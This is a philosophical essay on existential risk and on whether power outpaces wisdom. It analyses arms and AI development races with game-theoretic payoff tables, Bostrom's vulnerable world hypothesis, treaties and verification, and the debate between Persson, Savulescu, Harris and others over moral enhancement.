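Rivalry alone can produce the danger. In a simple example, two states can each build a new weapon or refrain. A state that builds alone gains 10 in security and influence, and the other loses 10. If both build, these effects cancel. Each weapon also adds a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would strike both states and that each values at −200. So every weapon lowers each state's expected payoff by 4, whoever built it. Each cell of the table gives state A's payoff first, then state B's.

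| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
| A builds | 6, −14 | −8, −8 |

If B refrains, A gets 6 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −8 by building and −14 by refraining. Building is better by 6 in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice. B reasons the same way, so both states build and each gets −8 instead of the 0 it would get if both refrained. Both already fully understand the risk, so more research into it would only confirm what they know.

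A binding agreement not to build gives both states a payoff of 0 without either having to learn anything or become kinder. But two other changes would also solve their problem, and these support the other readings of wisdom.

One is a higher risk. If each weapon adds more than 5 per cent, the builder's expected loss from the added risk exceeds the 10 it gains, and refraining becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the states had been underestimating the danger, learning the true risk can then be enough to stop them. Below the threshold, though, a greater danger only makes the outcome worse. At 4.9 per cent per weapon both states still build and each expects to lose 19.6, whereas at 5.1 per cent neither builds and they lose nothing. A state that valued the catastrophe at worse than −500, perhaps because it counted future generations, would refrain even at a risk of 2 per cent.

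The other change is in the states' motives. By building, a state gains 6 and lowers its rival's payoff by 14. If it gives the rival's payoff a weight *w* relative to its own, building is worth 6 − 14*w*, so it refrains once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A government that cared 40 per cent as much about foreigners as about its own citizens, which is quite a lot by historical standards, would still build. If only one of the two states cares enough to refrain, it gets −14 while its rival builds and gets 6. Its restraint halves the risk of catastrophe, but few governments would want to defend that outcome to voters.

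In this example, then, knowledge, motives and agreement can partly substitute for one another, and which of them would work depends on the numbers. The argument for agreement is practical. Governments can't choose how dangerous a weapon is, and they can hardly make their citizens care more about foreigners within a few years, but they have sometimes concluded a treaty in that time.

The states build partly because they want the prize and partly because half the risk falls on somebody else. If the technology instead produced electricity worth 5 to the builder and took nothing from the neighbour, the builder would still go ahead, because 5 is more than its own share of the risk. The two states together would lose 3. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides AI companies' reasons for building in a similar way and adds impatience. Making a builder pay for the risk it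 imposes on others would solve the electricity case but would not reduce impatience, which even a company with no rivals could have.

A treaty is also easier to reach between equal rivals. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would still gain 10, and B lose 10, if both built. B then does better not to build, because building would leave it with −18 instead of −14. A builds alone and gets 6, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it 0. B would have to offer A something worth at least 6, and would be willing to give up to 14. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, likewise finds that a laggard with little capability will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The laggard is then cautious because it is weak, and the leader may still be taking the risk.

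### When danger itself produces restraint

In the example, the gain from building is the same whatever the rival does, so there is one threshold. Other models have a middle range in which either racing or restraint can last. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each develop a technology at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows with that lead. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. When it is high enough, only restraint can last, even though the firms care only about profit and no government intervenes.

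*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies a similar pattern in a simpler game, where each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each. A player who takes risks against a safe opponent earns 121.6 if no disaster occurs, and the safe opponent earns 5.4. Both players take risks if the chance of disaster is below about 52 per cent, so a player may have good reason to accept an even chance of disaster. Both play safe if the chance is above about 92 per cent. Between these thresholds, either outcome can last. The exact numbers depend on the payoffs in the game.

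In the middle range, each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so, so each needs reassurance. Some heads of AI companies have described their position this way. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too, and he answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed that he would prefer this but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers don't show which game they are in, because the two states in the table would also both prefer mutual restraint to mutual building, and each would still cheat if it could.

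Danger also produces restraint only if the parties believe in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes that a country that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and governments would first have to accept a figure like that. After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the experts still put the risk of extinction at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. If two governments held those views about the weapon in the example above, one would refrain and the other would build it. Poor knowledge therefore makes coordination harder, though better knowledge alone may not be enough.

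More patience would not always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh cite Ord's view that a wiser society would proceed more cautiously, but reply that rivalry leads even patient firms to take excessive risks. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even against a rival that had already stopped. That point can be well past where a monopolist would stop.

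### A race that information makes more dangerous

In the examples so far, better knowledge of the danger either helps or makes no difference, but knowledge of one's rivals can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everybody.

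A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little, but when µ is small a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), when each knows only its own, and when each knows everybody's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

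| Weight of skill (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But among *n* equally placed teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Two teams with µ = 2 and full enmity (*e* = 1) therefore take every precaution.

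Once every team's capability is public, the gap between the best two teams matters most. The runner-up can overtake the leader by dropping precautions. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety until overtaking would be too dangerous to be worthwhile for the runner-up. That happens when the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves the winner with a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A team that didn't know how close its rival was would have no reason to cut its safety so far.

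The last row of the table is an exception, because public information is safer than private information there. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks according to that capability, and at low µ most teams are weak enough to take large risks. Keeping every team ignorant of all capabilities, including its own, is never worse than the alternatives, but it is hard to arrange. It is more useful to reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, and to reduce the number of teams by merging them. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the top left of the table rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

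Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close compete more. The first effect is usually stronger, so public information is usually safer than private information in this model. It is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, as in the races that Armstrong and colleagues assume.

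### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* treats poor coordination as one of several weaknesses in how the world is organised. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and he thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

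Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved. And people's motives vary widely: many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

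Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade, which is far short of extinction. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense even if its existential risk were much smaller than its risk of devastation.

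His types of vulnerability differ in what has gone wrong:

- Type 1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few ill-intentioned people are enough, as if anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating technology or to take a devastating risk.
- Type 2b: a great many people each have an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines that greenhouse gases had turned out to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.
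- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and people would have gone ahead with it even if they had been well coordinated. A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the Earth would be an example.

Type 0 is a failure of knowledge, which better coordination would not help prevent. Type 1 depends mainly on motives and policing. In Types 2a and 2b, normally motivated people cause the disaster because of the situation they are in.

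Bostrom illustrates Type 2a with an alternative history of the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect some of their weapons, especially those on submarines, to survive an attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. He asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, warheads easier to destroy and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have escaped nearly unharmed, or believed that it would, and each government would have had to fear that the other was thinking the same thing. These engineering details would have made the danger much greater even if the leaders had been just as wise as they were.

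Another of his examples resembles the two states in the table. In 1942 Edward Teller, then working on the American bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they might have tested the bomb, despite knowing and disliking the risk, because they would have feared that Hitler would not wait.

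Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. He expects only limited help from restricting technology or changing people's motives. The other two are policing that stops nearly every dangerous individual and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Policing mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities and doesn't solve the rivalry between states. A government with perfect control over its own territory can still start a war, and stronger domestic control has often helped governments fight larger wars.

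### Treaties and verification

An agreement changes the states' choices only if a state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the two-state example, any reliable penalty above 6 would be enough. The states may be able to punish each other. Suppose they face the same choice every year, each will build for ever once it catches the other building, and each values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's. A cheat gains 6 every year until its rival notices, and loses 8 every year afterwards. Ignoring the possibility that a catastrophe ends the game, cheating leaves a state better off only if its rival takes at least four years to notice. So patience helps in a repeated game if the states can detect cheating soon enough.

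In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion about firms that can develop a technology in secret before they release it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. This is compatible with the model in which publishing capabilities increases the danger, because the parties learn different things in each case. It is useful to know whether a rival is keeping its promise, but it can be dangerous to know that a rival who has promised nothing is only just behind. A laboratory inspection may well reveal both whether a rival is keeping its promise and how close behind it is.

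Countries have signed arms control treaties both with and without routine inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for about two decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Inspections don't fully explain the better result, because missiles are also easier to count than microbes. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of having broken it.

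Inspection alone does not create trust. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each suspect the other may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to ruin. Better monitoring can at first make things worse in the moderate case, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to go first. Stopping becomes safe for both only when detection is faster still. A treaty can reduce the temptation to wait by setting a date for everyone to stop.

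Bostrom doubts that governments will coordinate in time. It takes years to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions to carry it out, and one country may change its mind while another is still deciding. He cites the Cold War, when everyone accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, yet the arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads and cost more than ten trillion dollars. The example is weaker than it looks, because many governments believed that the weapons prevented a war and so did not see disarmament as the better outcome. But Bostrom is surely right that a treaty can take longer to arrange than a new weapon takes to spread.

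### The danger of a world authority

A world authority that could forbid dangerous weapons and enforce the ban would remove the states' dilemma, but it might also become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A bad national government has neighbours that may shelter its opponents, defeat it, or embarrass it by doing better, while a world government would have no neighbours. Bostrom himself warns that if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Such a tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's theory, which counts an inescapable dystopia as a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

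The strength of this objection depends on the size of the existential risk. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, as Ord estimated, and a world authority would halve it, the authority would reduce the risk by about 8 percentage points. If a permanent tyranny is as great a loss as extinction, the authority is worth having only if its own chance of becoming one is below 8 per cent. If the original risk is 1 in 60, the limit falls below 1 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny that accurately, and people who think the existential risk is small should be much more reluctant to accept such an authority.

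Bostrom says he has not weighed all the arguments for and against such an authority. He does respond to the fear that mass surveillance would lead to tyranny, and his responses might also apply to a world authority. Governments might set up a harsh system during a crisis, so starting a more careful one in calmer times could reduce the danger. Designers could also require several independent parties to consent before the system operated. He adds that global governance would need to deal only with the gravest matters, such as arms races and wars between great powers, and could leave everything else to the states.

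The last reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because an authority that can stop any state from building a weapon has to be stronger than every state, and its charter cannot guarantee that it will use that strength only for its original purpose. Bostrom also notes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough under his hypothesis. Russell expected something similar in 1924, a world government that would come by force and be cruel at first.

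The coordination reading calls for more authority over some technologies than others. Two states that can watch each other and respond in time may need only a treaty and some inspectors, and they can keep their armies in case the inspecting body abuses its power. This will not work for a weapon that lets one side destroy the other before it can respond, because the victim can't punish anyone afterwards. Against such a weapon, either the inspections must be good enough to find it before anyone can use it, or somebody must have the power to prevent every state from building it.

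## Wisdom as good motives

Treaties and inspectors restrain people who would otherwise build or use dangerous weapons. The claim that power is outpacing wisdom can also mean that the fault lies in what those people want.

Writers who take this view disagree about whose motives are to blame. Some blame human nature, which means nearly everyone needs to improve. Others worry more narrowly about the rare person who would like to kill millions. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, blames the few governments and companies that build the dangerous technologies and thinks it is a mistake to accuse humanity as a whole.

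### A morality that evolved for small groups

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008) and a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that human nature is poorly suited to the power of modern technology. As they explain in an article with the same title as the book, people lived for most of their history in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only a few acres. Evolution favoured moral feelings that helped group members cooperate with one another and compete with outsiders. People still have those feelings, but their technology now affects the whole planet for centuries.

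Persson and Savulescu (2017) list the relevant feelings in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*. People care a great deal about relatives and friends and very little about strangers. They care more about the near future than the distant future. One person suffering in front of them may move them as much as a crowd would, while a report of a million victims leaves them fairly calm. They also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and less responsible for harm they cause together with many others.

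A hunter with a stone axe could have all these traits without endangering anyone outside his valley. Nearly all of them contribute to climate change, because most of the victims are distant, unborn or known only as statistics, and no single driver's emissions make a noticeable difference.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracy will correct the problem, since the voters have the same biases. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which concerns a vote between a right option and a wrong one. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a bias lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Real elections are less predictable than this because voters influence one another, but adding more voters still doesn't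 remove a bias they all share.

### Why more knowledge could raise the danger

Persson and Savulescu's other concern is deliberate destruction. In 2008 they argued that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do equal good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, kill millions of people. In a population of billions, a few will want to do so unless humanity becomes much more moral, and nobody yet knows how to bring that about. Until somebody does, they concluded, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and making people cleverer would add to the danger by speeding up that progress.

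In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) disputes the opening claim. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in 2007, most of them within minutes, and that hardly anyone could save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies with the example of a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner over Detroit in 2009, probably saving all 290 people on board. He adds that smallpox vaccination has saved at least as many lives as the disease would have taken.

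Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day of the week, but could save as many people only if they happened to be present when that many were in danger. A human life also depends on countless conditions, so a killer has to remove only one, while a rescuer who restores one cannot guarantee the rest. And an attacker can choose his weapon, so a world vaccinated against smallpox might still be defenceless against Ebola.

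The difference between the harm and the good a person can do is greatest in the case of what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Stopping one attacker, for example, does not prevent a later attack.

Harris's examples show that a defence can be as quick as an attack, but not that it will work every time. Persson and Savulescu claim that harming is easier in general, but their conclusion requires only that at least one terrible weapon exists that a few people can use and nobody can reliably stop.

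Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objected that faster science might make moral improvement possible. Persson and Savulescu agree that finding the remedy may take more science, and they deny wanting to halt research. But they think technological progress has probably been for the worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, for as long as people can't handle its products responsibly. By their own argument, then, the research they recommend increases the danger until it succeeds.

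### Moral enhancement and its limits

As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. It might use education, drugs, genetic selection or engineering, or devices that act on the brain. They think both traits have a biological basis, and they cite evidence that identical twins strongly resemble each other in their sense of justice. They also cite evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men and commit fewer murders. Biomedical methods might therefore make men in general more like the men who already resemble women in these respects.

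The existing treatments that Persson and Savulescu mention are modest. *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019) describes Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, as a form of moral enhancement because it reduces impulsive violence. But impulsiveness is hardly the main fault of military leaders who plan a missile programme over ten years. The hormone oxytocin looks more relevant because it can make people kinder, but its effect tends to stop at their own group, so it would prepare them poorly for a nuclear crisis. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge this limit and say that moral reasoning would have to direct the stronger feelings towards outsiders.

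An improvement in motives can also be too small to change behaviour. In the earlier example of two rival states, both would still have built if a treatment had raised the weight each gave to the other's payoff from 10 to 40 per cent.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone developed it, should be compulsory. By 2017 they were calling their proposal "cautious". They claimed only that biomedical methods would probably be one indispensable means among several, and accepted that scientists had no treatment for many of the traits they had listed and might never find one. Their remaining claim is that the danger justifies the research, which is hard to object to but doesn't help anyone who has to reduce the risk in the next few decades.

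The proposal also faces the difficulty that Russell saw in injecting rulers with benevolence, since the people who must invent moral enhancement, pay for it and accept it are the same people whose morals it is supposed to improve. Persson and Savulescu admit that they see no satisfactory solution, but they point out that people often have better intentions in a calm moment than when tempted. Someone who knows that she will want to fly next summer, and thinks that she shouldn't, might take a treatment now to strengthen her resolve. This could work for a person with a weak will, but not for someone who sees nothing wrong with his plans, because he doesn't regret them even in a calm moment.

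### Harris on freedom and reason

Harris fears that moral enhancement would destroy the freedom that makes goodness worth having. He draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." People often know what is good but fail to do it, and Harris thinks freedom lies in this gap between knowing and doing. If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, doing right would no longer be a choice or a virtue. He adds that he would not want to sacrifice freedom for survival.

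Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people are free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that causes them to do what they think is good more often leaves them as free as a naturally decent person, who could not bring herself to commit a murder either. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment can fully determine them, and people remain free to do wrong.

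This defends the enhanced person's character well, but it does not address how she acquired it. Even philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism often distinguish a motive a person reaches by her own reflection from one somebody else has installed. A compulsory programme would also take away the freedom to refuse treatment, whether or not it reduced the freedom to act.

The dispute continued over the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to do something atrocious. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify taking away whatever freedom they lost. They add in *Enharrisment*, a further reply to Harris, that a device that undermines freedom isn't a moral enhancement as they understand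 the term, though it might still be justified. This seems right, because the God Machine is a form of perfect policing, which stops the crime without changing the motive. Most people already accept a mild version of this when the police stop someone from making nerve gas, and few of them would share Harris's preference for freedom if the alternative were extinction.

Harris's other objection is that reason already improves moral behaviour. He thinks that racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs about other groups, and that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced it within a century. He also doubts that a drug could weaken hatred of innocent people without weakening a decent person's anger at a torturer. He would therefore use teaching or cognitive enhancement to make people better informed and better at thinking. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone can know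 what is right and still not do it, as Harris admits. They suspect that hostility to outsiders often survives beneath official tolerance, citing the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

In a later reply, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes improving a person's morality from only making the person more motivated to be moral. The distinction exposes a weakness in Persson and Savulescu's proposal, because they describe moral enhancement as a stronger motivation to do what one *thinks* is just and beneficial. A terrorist who believes that justice demands a massacre already has plenty of that motivation, and more of it would make him more dangerous. They can reply that effective moral enhancement has to include good moral reasoning. But in the terrorist's case only the reasoning would help, which is what Harris says. Their proposal makes more sense for ordinary indifference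 to future generations, since most people already agree that their descendants matter but do little about it.

### Buchanan and Powell on flexible morality

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that evolution gave people such a narrow morality. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that people exclude outsiders in response to signs of threat that they meet while growing up. They compare this to the way certain water fleas grow armour only if they detect traces of a predator in the water. Where raids, epidemics and shortages are common, people learn to distrust strangers. In safe and prosperous societies, they can extend their concern much further, and Buchanan and Powell see human rights and laws against animal cruelty as examples.

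If Buchanan and Powell are right, the way to improve people's motives is to reduce disease, scarcity and insecurity. The chapter *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress* concludes that biomedical enhancement is "unlikely to be necessary or effective." They also warn that it could backfire. Altruism evolved because it helped groups in conflicts with other groups, so strengthening it might also increase hostility to outsiders.

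Persson and Savulescu accept much of this as an account of racism, but say that it leaves out most of their list. Favouritism towards relatives is common in palaces, where nobody is short of food. People neglect their own old age as well as their great-grandchildren's interests, and they can hardly see their older selves as members of a hostile group. Persson and Savulescu also think that Buchanan and Powell rely too much on official declarations. A European Union treaty requires governments to take full account of animal welfare, but farmers in the Union breed and kill billions of animals for food. In reply to the concern that altruism will bring hostility with it, they say that groups may have needed conflict to evolve altruism but not to maintain it.

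For existential risk, neglect of the distant future probably matters more than racism does, and on this point Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument. But people can reduce the effects of a stubborn trait without eliminating the trait itself. Millions of employees save for old age because their employers deduct contributions from their wages before they can spend the money, even though they prefer the present as much as ever. Persson and Savulescu would reply that voters first have to want such arrangements. Voters expect to draw their own pensions, and it's harder to persuade them to pay for a benefit that only people born in 2200 will enjoy.

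Buchanan and Powell's own theory gives reason to doubt that prosperity will be enough. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call an inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, and they expect some of the gains to disappear if harsh conditions return. A war or a severe famine would bring such conditions back, so sympathy for foreigners could be weakest when governments had the most reason to consider using their weapons.

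### A million people who could each cause a catastrophe

General improvement looks least promising when the danger comes from a few people. Persson and Savulescu expect that "perhaps millions" of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Suppose that 1,000,000 people can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so in a year is 0.9999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The yearly risk is therefore about 9.5 per cent, even though each person is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

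| | People with access | Each person's yearly chance | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Moral enhancement halves everyone's chance | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| Restrictions cut the number with access | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% |

These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how much moral enhancement would have to achieve. The catastrophe would still be nearly certain within a century even if a treatment halved the rate of attempted mass murder, which would be a great success. To match the restrictions in the last row, the treatment would have to make everyone a thousand times less likely to attack.

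In the formula, halving the number of people with access lowers the risk as much as halving everyone's chance, but restricting access is easier in practice. Governments already keep smallpox virus and weapons-grade plutonium away from nearly everybody, whereas nobody knows how to make a population a thousand times less dangerous. Restrictions also protect against carelessness. Harris quotes Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its village idiots, and that "just one could be too many." If half of each person's chance in the example came from accidents, a treatment that eliminated malice would still leave a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent.

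The last row assumes that the thousand people who keep their access are no worse than the rest. But people's motives vary widely, as Bostrom notes, and the risk might come almost entirely from a hundred fanatics who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in any year. The total yearly risk would again be about 9.5 per cent. The fanatics would be the most determined to keep their access, and if ten of them were among the remaining thousand, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent, a hundred times the figure in the table. Checking people's characters would then matter as much as reducing their number, but this would mean choosing people with good motives rather than trying to give everyone good motives.

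Voluntary enhancement would hardly affect such fanatics, because they would refuse it. A compulsory programme would need an authority able to find and treat them all, and such an authority could usually just take the weapon away. Persson and Savulescu's case is strongest where the authority could not remove the weapon, because the knowledge is public and the equipment is common in homes. Even there, as Harris points out, they demand a treatment that reaches everybody because a few malevolent people could cause disaster, yet they expect it only to reduce malevolence.

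### Kemp on the people who build the technology

Restricting access leaves the technology with the people who run state laboratories, armies and large companies. These people are not obviously safer than everyone else, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Kemp thinks most of the danger comes from such organisations, a view he set out in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he works, quotes the article's thesis that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power."

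In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp draws on the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years to argue that people are fundamentally egalitarian, and that rich elites obsessed with status have led their societies to collapse. In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry as the groups that produce the risk, and says the threats are "not about human nature."

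If Kemp is right, a small number of people are responsible for human-made existential risk, not humanity as a whole. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most people alive today have never had a say in whether to build them. Calling humanity immature means blaming a farmer in Bolivia for the decisions of a few officials in Washington and Moscow. Giving the farmer a drug to make him more altruistic would also make little sense. Kemp wants democratic control instead, with citizens' assemblies and juries that could question dangerous projects and stop them.

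Kemp's account fits nuclear weapons better than climate change. Fossil fuel companies have fought regulation, but they also sell petrol to billions of willing customers. In 2018, the yellow vest protests forced the French government to abandon a planned increase in fuel taxes. Persson and Savulescu could cite this as evidence that voters won't make sacrifices for the future. Kemp could answer that the government had just cut taxes on the rich, and that citizens might have accepted a fairer policy they had helped to design.

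The best reply to Kemp is that competition can push decent leaders into the same choices as bad ones. The historian Michael Bess (2022) writes that nuclear weapons will remain an existential threat as long as nations compete for power and dominance. The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb supports both sides. The government's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme in 1949, and President Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950 after a secret debate among a few people. This is the kind of decision Kemp condemns. But one of Truman's main reasons was that the Soviet Union could build the bomb too, and a jury of ordinary Americans hearing this might well have agreed with him.

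A change of decision-makers would help if the new ones stood to gain too little from the weapon to justify its risk. In the example of the two states, a state that built the weapon gained 10 but added 4 to its own expected losses from a catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the leaders but only 3 to ordinary citizens, who get little from their country's prestige or a company's profits. A citizens' assembly would then refuse to build the weapon whether or not the rival built it, because 3 is less than 4, and Kemp's remedy would work. But if the loser of the race can expect an invasion, the citizens have as much to fear as their leaders, and an assembly that cared only about its own country would build the weapon.

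Kemp recognises that these groups compete. Competition can help explain why their leaders behave badly, since a chief executive who holds back for safety may lose her investors to a rival and then lose her job. In that case, replacing ruthless leaders with kinder ones would bring only a temporary improvement unless the competition that selected the ruthless ones also changed.

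## Wisdom as a virtue of humanity as a whole

If a group keeps behaving badly after all its leaders have changed, the fault probably lies in the group as well as in the people who ran it. Ord applies this idea to humanity in his own reading of "wisdom". He treats humanity as a group agent, meaning a group that acts and can be judged as a single party, and calls its good and bad traits civilisational virtues and vices.

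In his 2020 podcast interview, Ord defined humanity's wisdom as its "ability to make wise decisions" for its own future. He compared humanity to a nation state, saying that people can ask what is in humanity's interest just as they ask whether a trade policy is in America's interest. By that standard, he found humanity "crazily impatient and imprudent."

### Traits that belong to a group

This reading is most distinctive if a group can have a virtue that its members lack. The futurist Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that it can. In science, for example, individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but the scientific community has routines for finding the mistakes and keeping the better theories, so it can be more truthful than its members.

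Groups can also have faults that none of their members has. Suppose three states vote on a treaty, and each will sign only if it thinks that a danger is real and that the treaty would reduce it.

| | Is the danger real? | Would the treaty reduce it? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every state is consistent, but the group accepts both reasons for signing and then refuses to sign. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work on group agents Sandberg discusses, have studied cases like this. The states could avoid the problem with a different procedure, such as voting on each reason and letting the results decide whether they sign. They would then sign, even though no state had become wiser.

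Philosophers disagree about whether good behaviour is enough for a group virtue. Miranda Fricker requires the members to commit themselves to a goal because it is good, and to achieve it reliably. Donald Beggs requires only that the group stably behaves well. Sandberg applies both accounts to a market that makes everybody richer while each trader thinks only of his own profit. The market has a group virtue on Beggs's account but not on Fricker's.

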